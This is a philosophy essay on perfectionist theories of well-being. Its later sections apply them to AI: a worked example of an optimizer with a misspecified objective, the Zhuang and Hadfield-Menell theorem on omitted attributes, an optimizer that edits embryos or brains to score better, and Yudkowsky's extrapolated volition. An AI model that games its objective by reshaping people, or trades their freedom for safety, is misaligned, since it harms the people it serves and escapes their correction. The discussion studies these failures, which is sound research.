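The same thing happens with practical rationality. Sher takes its goal to be basing one's decisions on one's weightiest reasons. The two wheat breeders may have done this equally well, so his account doesn't distinguish them, and he accepts that he is not valuing achievement. Bradford takes the goal to be achievement, which does distinguish them, but again it is unclear what justifies this choice.

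Perfectionists also have to show that reaching the goal affects how well someone exercised the capacity. Two archers may draw, aim and release equally well, and a gust of wind may then carry one arrow wide. Both were trying to hit the target, as target archery requires, but it doesn't follow that the one who hit it shot better. Von Kriegstein thinks that his two university applicants exercised their capacities equally, and that this judgment is just as plausible if we add that the capacities aim at success.

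Sher could reply that he locates the good in exercising a capacity successfully, not in how well it is exercised, and that the archer who missed did not succeed. This avoids the difficulty, but it changes the principle. Perfectionists began by claiming that it is good for us to develop and use what is in our nature. The new claim is that it is good for us to reach the goals our nature sets, even when reaching them depends on the wind. Someone might well accept the first claim and not the second. Von Kriegstein also notes that Sher introduces the idea partly "to avoid the absurd implication that virtually all lives are good", which suggests that Sher was looking for a way to improve the list.

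Cicero made a similar complaint about Aristotle's followers, who claimed both that virtue is sufficient for happiness and that good fortune makes a happy life happier. In *De Finibus*, their spokesman Piso replies that all wise people are happy, but some can be happier than others. Cicero tells him that his position is "in urgent need of strengthening".

Von Kriegstein acknowledges that none of this refutes perfectionism. He thinks there is probably a coherent version with a plausible list, and that people who find the Perfection Principle convincing in itself have good reason to look for it. He is addressing people who are still choosing a theory. He compares perfectionism to hedonism, which may be able to explain why a virtuous life is better than a life of crime. A committed hedonist should try to work out such an explanation, but it would be odd to become a hedonist just to have one.

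### Is the idea of an essence already moral?

Perfectionists might also arrange the fit without meaning to. Hurka asks us to imagine people without a certain property and judge whether they would still be human. If our sense of what is essential already depends on what we value, someone who uses this method honestly will tend to find that the essential properties are the valuable ones.

Psychologists and philosophers have studied a related question, what people believe about a person's "true self". In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to think behaviour reflects someone's true self if they consider the behaviour morally good. People with different moral views therefore see different true selves in the same person. The effect didn't depend on whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or feelings,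 although Aristotle's followers would expect us to identify a person with his reason. In 2018 Julian De Freitas, Knobe and others reported a similar pattern in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of other people.

These findings are about what people believe individuals are like deep down, not what they believe it is to be human. Someone who believes that a cruel man is good underneath may still excuse envy and cowardice as "only human". So the experiments don't show that people would leave the bad traits out of human nature, and they don't test Hurka's thought experiments.

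The experiments also don't show that essences are value-laden. Jurors may be quicker to believe that an ugly defendant is guilty, but guilt still doesn't depend on looks. The experiments do suggest that we should be careful about relying on intuitions about what someone really is. Chemists could check whether a yellow metal was really gold by examining its atomic structure, but perfectionists have no test as good. Their best check is probably Hurka's other method, which asks what explains human behaviour, because anyone can compare explanations without first deciding whom to admire. But this method also seemed the most likely to let hostility back in.

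An account of human nature can mention value without making a value judgment, however. David Brink describes human nature in normative terms, and Bradford defends him against the charge that this is circular. She says the normative part of his description only emphasises how central rational agency is to us. Humans can ask what they have reason to do, just as judges apply the law, and one can report either fact without saying what the right answers are.

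### Telling adjustment from tailoring

Sobel allowed that a theorist may adjust her account of human powers and her judgments about particular goods to fit each other, as long as something besides the judgments influences the account. We need some way to tell when this condition holds, and an example from astronomy may help. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. To save the theory, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This adjustment also implied where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers looked there and found Neptune.

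Moral philosophers can't point a telescope at anything, but they can do something similar in two steps:

1. Set aside the judgment that prompted the adjustment, and see whether any reason to make it remains.
2. Apply the adjusted theory to cases that played no part in the adjustment, and count its mistakes against it.

An adjustment that passes the first step is legitimate, and the second step shows how much it supports the theory. If no reason for the adjustment remains once we set the judgment aside, the theorist has tailored the theory to fit the judgment, even if the result is true.

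Hurka's measure of how well someone exercises theoretical rationality does fairly well on this question. It counts both how many beliefs a person has and how they are connected. Reasoning is largely a matter of connecting beliefs, so there is a reason to count connections that doesn't appeal to value. Applied to aims instead of beliefs, the same measure ranks reorganising a hospital above flicking a pea into a glass. Nobody had to adjust the measure to get this result, so the fit seems to be discovered rather than arranged. But the measure also ranks the interrogator's career above the nurse's, and Hurka is right not to hide this by adding a clause about torture.

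His preference for knowledge over justified belief fails the first step, because he chose knowledge as the most valuable of several interpretations. His suggestion, in the same book, that humans are "essentially situated" does slightly better, since we live in the world and depend on it, but this is equally true of both historians. Kraut's exclusion of cruelty also fails, since his only reason is that he sees no merit in it.

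Pain is a more complicated case. Bradford explains its badness by our standing end of feeling good rather than bad. Even if we set aside the judgment that pain is bad, almost everybody has this end, so she has an independent reason to mention it. The account also has consequences she didn't choose. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who believes that he ought to suffer and whose end is to feel bad. It seems to follow that pleasure is bad for him and pain is good, so a moment of spontaneous pleasure would be bad for him and his terrible guilt afterward would be good.

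Fletcher finds this a bit odd but thinks a perfectionist could reasonably accept it, perhaps because we have trouble imagining what it is like to be such a person. A theory that sometimes gives us reason to revise our judgments in this way at least does more than restate them. The case of the newborns is different, because there is no comparable doubt that their pain is bad.

Another warning sign is an explanation so flexible that the second step can't go wrong. In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford discusses Ronald, who would rather be a farmer than a physicist. It seems better for him to farm, although physics may look like the greater perfection. Bradford answers that Ronald's preference, or the extra pleasure, gives him a reason to farm, so in farming he responds to good reasons and exercises his rational capacity. This is clever, but she could have said the same about physics if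 Ronald had preferred it, and the same answer would presumably work for someone who preferred to do nothing much.

So the answer can fit whatever we already believe about Ronald, unless the theory specifies which reasons are good. If Bradford had an independent account of reasons, she could find out that Ronald was wrong to farm, and her explanation would be more valuable. Without one, we can't count his case as evidence that the good consists in developing human nature.

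A theorist can also arrange a fit in a way that the first step doesn't detect. If she tries enough criteria of human nature, she will eventually find one that gives a good list, and she can usually think of an independent reason for it afterwards. Hurka considered three other criteria before settling on properties essential to humans and conditioned on life, and he had some rationale for each change. But the friend with the restaurants could also have had sensible reasons for asking about the baker, then the butcher, then the greengrocer. The more suppliers he had to try before one fitted, the less that fit would mean.

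## Why would developing one's nature be good at all?

Suppose a perfectionist found a criterion that picked out exactly the valuable human capacities, without adjusting it to get that result. She could then say that knowledge, achievement and friendship all develop capacities central to human nature, but we could still ask why that makes them good. Similarly, someone might learn that five restaurants he likes all buy their bread from the same baker. This explains why he likes them only if there is something good about the bread.

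Gwen Bradford calls this the deep problem, and she raises it in *Problems for Perfectionism* after answering the older objections. She grants that perfectionism unifies the items on a list of goods, and that it may help us add items or spot ones that don't belong. But describing what the items share doesn't yet explain why they are good. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, quote her question, "Why is developing human capacities good?"

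Solving the selection problem would still leave the deep problem of why developing our nature is good at all. But if perfectionists knew why it is good, they could use that reason to tell which parts of our nature matter. Similarly, someone who knows that oily fish is good for the heart because of a certain kind of fat can work out that walnuts may be good for it too, while someone who knows only that doctors recommend fish has to keep asking the doctors. Without such a reason, perfectionists are always tempted to choose capacities by looking at the list of goods they want to explain.

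Much of Hurka's work doesn't depend on an answer. Hurka (2014) explains in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* that only three chapters of his 1993 book are about human nature. The other eight cover topics such as how to add up perfectionist goods and balance them against each other, and he thinks one could defend that part of the theory without mentioning human nature. Bradford agrees that studying the structure of goods can be fruitful, but thinks it is no substitute for a foundation.

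### Hurka's direct argument

Hurka also defends the Perfection Principle itself. He argues that developing human nature is an attractive ideal in its own right, that philosophers who disagreed about much else have shared it, and that it concerns the properties that make us what we are.

The ideal has some appeal. Shea and Kintz point to the common thought that people should live up to their potential, and parents tell a clever son who sleeps until noon that he is wasting himself. But people usually mean the individual's own potential. They tell a woman with a remarkable voice that she is wasting it, but not a woman with an average one, although singing is a capacity humans share. Nor do they say it to a man with a remarkable gift for forging signatures. So the familiar thought seems to favour developing talents that are unusual and worth having, which isn't the same as developing capacities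 that all humans share.

Agreement among philosophers also gives the view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Spinoza and T. H. Green to the perfectionists Hurka names, and Aquinas and Marx, who are on both lists, seem to agree on little else. However, Aquinas, Marx and Green all studied Aristotle closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. They may also share less than it appears. Bradford notes that John Rawls, in one of the first discussions of perfectionism as a type of theory, described it in terms of achieving human excellence and didn't mention human nature. Perhaps people are attracted to excellence, and human nature is one of several theories about what excellence consists in.

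Hurka's remaining consideration is that the ideal concerns properties that "make humans humans". This helps explain why human nature seems a more serious basis for a theory of the good than, say, being tall. But a property can make something what it is without being worth developing. Love of money makes a miser a miser, yet nobody thinks it would be good for him to love money more. Hurka could reply that a miser can stop being a miser, whereas none of us can stop being human. But we can't stop being mortal either, and that doesn't make mortality good for us.

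These considerations make the Perfection Principle a reasonable starting point for someone who already finds it attractive, but they give others very little reason to accept it. Hurka might not mind, since he thinks of the principle as a basic moral claim, which doesn't follow from anything else. But von Kriegstein, who finds the principle only somewhat plausible, doubts that it is strong enough to support the rest of the theory when it conflicts with other judgments.

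### Flourishing by definition

Bradford considers an Aristotelian answer, which Richard Kraut represents. On this view, to develop one's natural powers is to flourish, and to flourish just is to live well, so someone who wonders whether flourishing is good for him has misunderstood the word.

"Flourishing" can mean either living well or developing our natural powers. Living well is of course good for us, but under either meaning we don't yet know that developing our natural powers is living well. Bradford objects that the Aristotelian has only told us what it is to be a good instance of a human being. That still leaves Dorsey's question of why humankind should be the kind that matters.

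Shea and Kintz endorse Kraut's argument that "good for" expresses a relation between a thing and a creature, so what is good for a creature must depend on what sort of creature it is. Coffee, for example, is good for a tired spouse and poisonous to a dog. But a hedonist can accept this example, because the difference in their bodies means that coffee makes the spouse feel better and the dog feel terrible. The example shows that human nature affects which things benefit us, which every theory of well-being allows, but not that developing human nature is itself the benefit.

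### Nozick and organic unity

Another approach is to argue that developing human capacities is an instance of a more basic kind of value. Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) offers organic unity as a candidate. Roughly, he thought that things have value in themselves to the extent that they bring diverse parts together into a tightly connected whole, as a good painting does with colours and shapes and a good scientific theory does with observations. If a person who reasons well and carries out complex plans brings the same kind of unity to her beliefs and aims, that would explain why using those capacities is good. Bradford isn't sure that Nozick himself accepted this version of perfectionism, but his theory of value would support it.

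Nozick's proposal fits surprisingly well with Hurka's account of knowledge and achievement. Hurka ranks beliefs and aims partly by how they are connected, and Nozick can explain why those connections should matter.

Shea and Kintz report two objections from Bradford. One is that few philosophers accept Nozick's theory of value. The other is that the theory makes human nature irrelevant, because organic unity explains why developing our capacities is good, and our capacities only happen to produce it. If a drug gave people a wholly inhuman way of perceiving that brought more things together than reason does, Nozick's theory would imply that we should take the drug and neglect our reason.

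Being valuable is also different from being good for someone. A cathedral may have a great deal of organic unity, but it makes no sense to say that it is doing well. So even if Nozick is right about what makes things valuable, a perfectionist would have to explain why having more of that value in a life makes it better for the person living it. The interrogator's long, well-organised career also has at least as much unity as most careers.

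### Aquinas on being and goodness

Shea and Kintz try to provide a deeper theory that keeps human nature at the centre. They draw on Aquinas, who held that being and goodness are really the same thing, though the words differ in meaning. By "being" he means actuality, as opposed to mere potential. A cheetah cub can't yet run at 70 miles an hour. An adult lying in the shade has the power to do it but isn't using it, and when she sprints she fully actualises that power. She exists the whole time, but on Aquinas's view she is most completely a cheetah, and in that sense has more being, when she uses the powers characteristic of cheetahs. If being and goodness are the same, she also has more goodness. Human beings likewise become more complete as human beings when they think, choose freely and make friends, and their good consists in this.

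An obvious objection is that diseases and atrocities exist but aren't good. Shea and Kintz reply that evil is a lack of something a creature ought to have, given its nature. Being unable to run is bad for a cheetah but not for a maple tree. Disease is a lack of health, and loneliness is a lack of friendship. Their reply works less well for pain, which isn't among their examples, because a toothache doesn't seem to be a lack of anything.

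Hurka dismissed the doctrine in 1993 as "an obviously expendable accretion" and asked whether it gave perfectionism any new foundation. Shea and Kintz think it does, because once we trace the good of human beings back to being itself, the only question left is why goodness is good, which isn't a sensible question.

This is right if being and goodness are the same thing, as water and H2O are. But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and the claim about being and goodness needs support too. Shea and Kintz argue that goodness can't be anything other than being, because whatever distinguished the two would either not exist or be less than fully actual, and therefore less perfect. The last step assumes that the more actual something is, the better it is, and someone who asks why developing our capacities is good is asking for a reason to believe that.

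Shea and Kintz argue that if Aquinas is right, perfectionists can explain why developing one's nature is good. They leave open how to specify the characteristic human capacities, which matters because people have the potential to become cruel and frail as well as wise. They would say that a cruel man's will lacks its proper order. To know that, we need to know which order is proper to a human will, and we can't learn this from the identity of being and goodness.

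### What rational agents must value

T. H. Green and David Brink start from the person who asks why developing her nature would be good. Someone who wonders whether she has any reason to develop her rational capacities is already using them and trusting them to guide her, so it seems she can't coherently regard them as worthless. In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, Brink counts Aristotle, Mill and Green as philosophers who ground perfectionist ideals in a conception of human beings as agents.

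Unlike Hurka's appeal to an attractive ideal, this argument is supposed to persuade people who don't find that ideal attractive. But relying on something doesn't commit a person to valuing it for its own sake. A hiker relies on her map and has to care whether it is accurate, but she needn't think that spending more time reading maps would make her life better. Similarly, a woman might use her reason to decide to spend her life on a beach, thinking as little as possible. She might be making a mistake, but she doesn't seem to be contradicting herself.

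Even if all rational agents must value their reason for its own sake, this would be a fact about what they value, and Dorsey's objection in *Prudential Perfectionism* to Green and Brink would still apply.

### Does everyone have the same problem?

The complaint that list theorists don't explain their goods also applies to hedonists and desire theorists. Bradford concludes that the deep problem likewise extends beyond perfectionism, and that every theory of well-being needs the justification that perfectionism lacks.

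This is a fair reply to a hedonist who rejects perfectionism for lacking a foundation. Shea and Kintz agree that it neutralises the problem in debates between theories, but they don't find it satisfying, because we would still like to know why developing one's nature would be good.

Bradford's reply that perfectionism ends in an unexplained principle is much less useful against list theorists, because perfectionists claim to improve on the bare list by explaining it. A list theorist can ask why it is all right to leave one principle unexplained but not five goods. The natural answer is that one is fewer than five, but the five are more obviously good. Most people are surer that friendship is good for them than that developing human nature is.

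It is generally fine to explain obvious things by less obvious ones. Physicists explain why ice floats by how its molecules are arranged, and though nobody can see molecules, physicists have plenty of other evidence that they exist. The direct arguments were supposed to give perfectionists similar independent evidence, but provided rather little.

Everyone has to stop explaining somewhere, but hedonists can stop at a more comfortable point than perfectionists. If someone asks why agony is bad for people, it is natural to answer that it hurts, and most of us feel no need to go further. Fletcher uses this when he separates theorists who can treat the badness of pain as basic from those who must explain it further. Hedonists find it hard to justify the claim that only pleasure is good, but perfectionists face doubts earlier, because it is natural to wonder whether developing human nature is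 good at all.

### Prinzing's second level

Prinzing thinks perfectionism can help its rivals with their version of the problem. He distinguishes first-order theories, which explain why a particular thing is good for someone (for example, because it pleases her), from second-order theories, which explain why having that property makes things good for her. Hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory are all first-order theories. Prinzing argues that perfectionism makes more sense as a second-order theory.

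He supports this by showing how odd perfectionism sounds as a first-order theory. If a philosopher asks why it was good for her to publish a paper, "because it fulfilled your nature" tells her almost nothing. It helps to add that she used her intellect skilfully and that people are intellectual beings, but then her nature comes in only at the second step of the explanation. Dorsey, by contrast, offers his perfectionism as a first-order theory.

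On Prinzing's view, the first-order theory we end up with depends on what we think people are. Suppose Ruth spends a year restoring an old wooden boat. She is cold and bad-tempered for most of it, and the work damages her back, but she achieves her goal when the boat floats in the spring.

| If Ruth is basically a... | Doing well means... | The year went... |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of experience | Having pleasant experiences | Badly, because she was miserable |
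| Agent | Pursuing her goals successfully | Well, because the boat floats |
| Organism | Having a body that works properly | Badly, because of her back |

The first and last rows agree only by accident. If Ruth had whistled happily through the whole year, the year would have gone well for her as a subject of experience but no better for her as an organism. If perfectionism is about our nature as subjects of experience, it supports hedonism. If it is about our nature as agents, it supports a theory on which achieving one's goals is good, and if it is about our nature as organisms, it supports one on which health is good.

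Prinzing thinks many philosophers already reason this way without noticing it. Some hold that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experience, because otherwise it wouldn't "touch" her. This makes sense if a person is only a subject of experience, and Prinzing suggests that people who reject the claim do so because they think a person is more than that. Antti Kauppinen similarly says that happiness is the good of experiencers, meaningfulness is the good of agents, and we are both. The old objection that hedonism offers people a life fit for pigs also seems to depend on a view about what people are.

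The direction of the reasoning isn't always clear, however. Someone might conclude that only experiences matter to how well people's lives go because she thinks of people as subjects of experience. Or she might describe people as subjects of experience because she already thinks that only experiences matter, in which case the description doesn't support her theory.

A second-order theory could also explain why different things are good for different creatures. If cats are only experiencers and we are agents as well, then hedonism might be true of cats but not of us. Eden Lin objects that perfectionism can't support the idea that different theories of welfare are true of different creatures, since it is itself a theory of welfare that would apply to all of them. Prinzing replies that Lin overlooks the distinction between first-order and second-order theories. One second-order theory could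 apply to every creature and lead to different first-order theories for each, and that seems right.

None of this solves the deep problem. If Ruth asks why it is good for her to do well as an agent, Prinzing has no third level of explanation to offer. He claims only to go one step further than most theorists.

### Which description is the right one?

Prinzing hopes his proposal will give hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists a new way to settle their disagreement. They could find out independently what people are, and then see which theory follows.

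But Ruth is a subject of experience, an agent and an organism, just as Dorsey is a philosopher and a baseball fan as well as a human being. So Prinzing needs a rule for picking the right description. This is the selection problem again, applied to descriptions of a person instead of her capacities.

Prinzing suggests asking what we are most fundamentally. Philosophers of personal identity discuss a similar question. Some think each of us is an animal, which could go on living in a permanent coma. Others think each of us is essentially a mind, and would no longer exist after permanently losing the capacity for consciousness. If the first group were right and we put "organism" into Prinzing's theory, health would be the only thing good in itself for Ruth, and a year of misery that left her body unharmed would not have been bad for her in itself.

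Hardly anybody would accept this. We would say instead that we are fundamentally animals in the sense that matters to how long we exist, but that a different sense of what we are matters to how well our lives go. That is reasonable, but we would be saying it because we didn't like the result, so we would not be using the theory of what we are to settle the disagreement about well-being.

Prinzing himself prefers several descriptions to one. He thinks that we are organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, and that this is why health, happiness, success and close relationships are good for us. This list is plausible and avoids the absurd result about Ruth. Yet people are also rivals, and doing well as a rival means coming out ahead of others. If Prinzing leaves this description out because beating others isn't good in itself, he is choosing descriptions by their value.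 He could say instead that rivalry is just one part of being social, but so is friendship. He would then have to explain why doing well as a social being means having friends rather than outranking people.

His method might still put some pressure on hedonists, since it is hard to believe that Ruth, who has spent a year rebuilding a boat, is nothing but a subject of experience. Hedonists can avoid the pressure by declining to say what people fundamentally are. They need only claim that pleasure is good because of how it feels, and they can say this about Ruth's pleasure whether she is an animal, an agent or a mind.

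## Would an optimizer extrapolating from human nature find the right goods?

When a theory of human nature selects a trait that is clearly not worth pursuing, philosophers notice and reconsider the theory. Williams pointed out that fire-making is distinctively human, but nobody took this as a reason to light more fires. An optimizer, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a stated objective, would light more fires if it followed such a theory, unless its objective or the people running it prevented this. Imagining an optimizer that follows a perfectionist theory is therefore a good way to find out what the theory implies when nobody corrects it.

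"Extrapolating from human nature" could mean two things. An optimizer might follow reductive perfectionism, working out which capacities are central to the human species and promoting their development as far as its resources allow. Or it might study people's choices, feelings and arguments, infer what they would want after reflection, and promote that. In the second case, human nature matters because it shapes what people would want, but nothing is good merely because it develops a human capacity.

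### One bad item on the list

Suppose an optimizer has studied human beings and concluded that their nature consists in acquiring knowledge, keeping up friendships and making fires. Knowledge and friendship are real goods, and fire-making is a mistake. The optimizer has a budget of B hours to divide among them. If it spends a hours on knowledge, b on friendship and f on fires, its score is

√a + √b + 0.1f

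The square roots mean that each extra hour of knowledge or friendship adds less than the one before. Fires have a low weight, as a perfectionist would expect if they kept fire-making on the list but insisted its benefit was tiny. Since fires are in fact worth nothing, the true value of the result is √a + √b.

The optimizer puts each hour where it adds most to the score. After a hours of knowledge, an extra hour adds about 1/(2√a), which is large at first and falls to 0.1 when a reaches 25. Friendship works the same way. An hour of fire-making always adds 0.1. With a budget of up to 50 hours, the optimizer makes no fires, and anyone watching would think it had the right list. Every hour beyond 50 goes to fires.

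| Budget | Knowledge | Friendship | Fires | True value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 25 | 9,950 | 10 | 141.4 |

Reducing the weight only raises the budget at which the optimizer starts making fires. If each hour of fires added 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would start at 500,000.

The result changes if fires also have diminishing returns, so that the last term is 0.1√f. The optimizer then makes a few fires from the start, but they never take more than about 0.5% of the budget. With 10,000 hours, it spends about 50 on fires and loses about 0.25% of the possible value. Even if it made the much worse mistake of giving √f the same weight as the other terms, fires would take a third of the budget and the loss would be about 18%.

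The shape of the returns therefore matters more than the size of the mistake. Fires take over when their returns stay constant while those of the real goods diminish. If knowledge and friendship also had constant returns, at one point an hour, the optimizer would spend no time on fires.

Perfectionism doesn't settle whether the benefit of a capacity shrinks with repetition, because perfectionists value both developing capacities and exercising them. Development has something like a ceiling, since nobody gets noticeably better at making fires by making the ten-thousandth one. But the ten-thousandth fire may exercise the capacity just as much as the tenth did. A perfectionist who says that a trivial trait has only a tiny benefit also needs to say that this benefit shrinks with repetition.

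The example also understates the possible damage by assuming that the mistake is merely useless. Accounts that identify human nature with typical traits may include hostility to outsiders, which does harm. If each hour of hostility added 0.1 to the score and subtracted 0.1 from the true value, then at a budget of 10,000 the optimizer would score 1,005 and the true value would be −985.

### One good missing from the list

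Suppose the optimizer includes no mistaken trait but omits friendship, so that its score is just √a. It spends every hour on knowledge. With a budget of B hours, the true value is √B instead of the achievable √(2B), a loss of about 29% at any budget. With 100 hours the result is worth 10 instead of 14.1, and with 10,000 hours it is worth 100 instead of 141.4. If the optimizer both omits friendship and includes fires at a constant 0.1 per hour, it stops acquiring knowledge after 25 hours, so with 10,000 hours the result is worth 5.

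Losing 29% seems rather mild for a world without friends. The loss is this small because the example adds the two goods together, so enough knowledge can make up for a lack of friendship. If the true value were √a multiplied by √b, a world without friendship would be worth nothing, however much people knew. Most people's view of friendship probably lies somewhere in between.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about omissions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. If the robot's optimizing settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources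 to raise one that the objective includes, as happened with friendship in the example.

They add that this outcome may not be bad. Showing that optimizing an incomplete objective eventually makes things arbitrarily bad requires further conditions. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. In the example, the minimum for friendship is zero hours, and the result is still worth something at that point, so things don't become arbitrarily bad.

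Pain can make life much worse before it reaches its limit, and perfectionists have more trouble accounting for its badness than for almost anything else. An optimizer working from a list of human capacities might therefore leave out pain, which is the kind of thing that is most dangerous to omit.

The theorem concerns omission, so it doesn't cover fires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with designers who care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but who tell a recommendation system to optimize only revenue and engagement. The overall result improves for a while before it gets worse, so here, as with the fires, early success is poor evidence that the list is right.

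They also consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Suppose people start with 50 hours each of knowledge and friendship, and the budget then grows to 10,000. An optimizer that had to leave friendship alone would spend 9,950 hours on knowledge, for a result worth about 107, which is slightly better than 100 but still far from 141. The second is to let the person revise the objective over time. Combining the two reaches the best possible outcome under certain assumptions. However, the person in the model can always tell which attributes currently matter most to her. She corrects the list using her own judgment, so the remedy doesn't depend on what human nature is like.

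### Making people easier to perfect

A powerful enough optimizer could also leave the list alone and change the people. Whether this would count as success depends on the theory.

Under Hurka's theory, an optimizer would have little to gain by changing human nature to make it easier to perfect. If rationality is essential to humans, no optimizer can make it inessential. At most it could replace humans with another kind of creature, but Hurka's basic principle is about developing human nature. Making people simpler wouldn't help either, because Hurka measures how many beliefs and aims a person has and how well they fit together, not how much of her potential she has used. The optimizer would have reason to make people cleverer, but not kinder, except where unkindness sets back other people's development. A drawback of Hurka's measure is that someone with a severe cognitive disability scores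 low on it, however fully she uses the powers she has.

Kraut's developmentalism seems more exposed, since he holds that people flourish by making full use of the powers they naturally have early in life. Suppose the optimizer edits embryos so that children are born with only the beginnings of a few simple powers, such as walking, humming and stacking blocks. They master these by age four and enjoy them for the rest of their lives. Kraut could object that engineered powers aren't natural. But if doctors edited an embryo to prevent a lung disease, running would surely still be good for the child. He could instead say that the natural powers are those of the species, so the block-stackers are stunted. That reply works while there are unedited people to compare them with, but it is less clear what he should say once the optimizer has edited everyone.

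Neo-Aristotelians would face a similar question. At first, the edited children would seem defective, like jellyfish with missing tentacles. After enough generations, a visitor who studied them might rightly describe a new form of life whose members were perfectly healthy. Michael Thompson could say that human beings had died out, and most of us would think this a terrible loss. But the new form of life's own standard wouldn't count it as a loss.

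On Dorsey's view, people flourish by getting what they coherently value. An optimizer could work hard to give them satisfying careers and lasting marriages, or it could more easily alter their brains so that they cared only about cartoons. To condemn the alteration, Dorsey would have to settle a question he leaves open, whether some things are inappropriate to value. Sher's view has a related problem, because an optimizer could change which goals are nearly universal and hard to give up, choosing ones that are easy to reach.

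Bradford's account of pain produces perhaps the strangest case. She explains the badness of pain by people's standing end of feeling good, so an optimizer could eliminate that badness either by removing the pain or by removing the end and leaving the pain as it was. Someone in agony who no longer had that end wouldn't be failing at anything. Kauppinen avoids this result by making the aim part of the unpleasant experience itself, so removing the aim would also remove the unpleasantness.

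Perfectionists can reply that tampering with people in these ways is wrong, whatever the theory of well-being implies. They may well be right, but the optimizer in the example is guided only by a theory of what is good for people.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI far more capable than we are should start from what people would want on reflection. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

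Yudkowsky extends this to everyone. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act on it only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority. Less agreement should be needed to block something than to bring it about.

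The proposal relies heavily on the condition about the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred of Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred became more like the person he wants to be, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve. He distinguishes what is human, which is what we are, from what is "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were.

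Yudkowsky's answer to the selection problem is to have the AI extrapolate people's ability to judge between parts of their own nature, such as compassion and hatred, rather than the results of one person's judgment. He objects that anyone who simply told the AI to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred would already have decided that compassion was better, and that this decision would itself have come from a human mind.

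He also argues against short lists. He estimates that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers gave an AI rough copies of ten of them, it would disregard the rest, and might, for example, keep people safe at the cost of their freedom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a similar point in their model. His argument also counts against a perfectionist who gives an optimizer only theoretical and practical rationality, unless those two capacities cover everything that matters.

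On this proposal, knowledge would be good for people only if they would want it, so the proposal isn't a form of perfectionism. But it looks perfectionist in one respect. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, not if they were angrier or more competitive, and knowing more and thinking faster are improvements in what Hurka calls theoretical rationality. A perfectionist might say that Yudkowsky has selected the capacities that matter without saying so. He can answer that this is only a starting point, and that the process may revise its own rules if people's extrapolated wishes favour different ones. Still, a process that began by making people more competitive might lead to different revisions.

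The starting point also matters when the AI extrapolates from a baby. Yudkowsky suggests that if the AI extrapolated only from a six-month-old's mind, the result might never become anything like a human adult, since only the baby's genes and parents direct it toward adulthood. He thinks it would be a mistake to divert infants from that path. Kraut would agree, because he thinks growing up is good for a child whatever she wants. Yudkowsky instead relies on most people wanting children to grow up, and allows that they might turn out not to want this.

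He acknowledges that the result could be ugly. If only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation, the other 80% might allow anyone to create conscious beings and torture them. He hopes the process "seeks out the light in human nature", but says he isn't sure. He considers appointing a Last Judge, who would review the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or stop it.

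He also sees the danger of trying one procedure after another until the result is pleasant. He suggests allowing the programmers about three attempts, and says it would be gerrymandering to search for a solution that suits them especially well. Perfectionists who try out one criterion of human nature after another need a similar limit.

In a later paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Nick Tarleton (2010) presents the proposal as an alternative to programming an AI with any particular moral theory. This is its main attraction for someone who doubts that perfectionists have found the right capacities. But the AI still has to learn what people are like before it can extrapolate anything.

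### What behaviour doesn't reveal

An AI could try to learn what people want by watching what they do, for example through inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so their actions don't always get them what they want. If Fred reaches for an empty box, his action fits equally well with his wanting a diamond and being wrong about where it is, or wanting an empty box and being right.

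Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions from it. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

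A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation, and find that some of the simplest ones are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always chooses the worst option.

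Each of these needs little more than a record of her behaviour and a few lines of code. They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it specifies which errors people make and how large those errors are. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for the same goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

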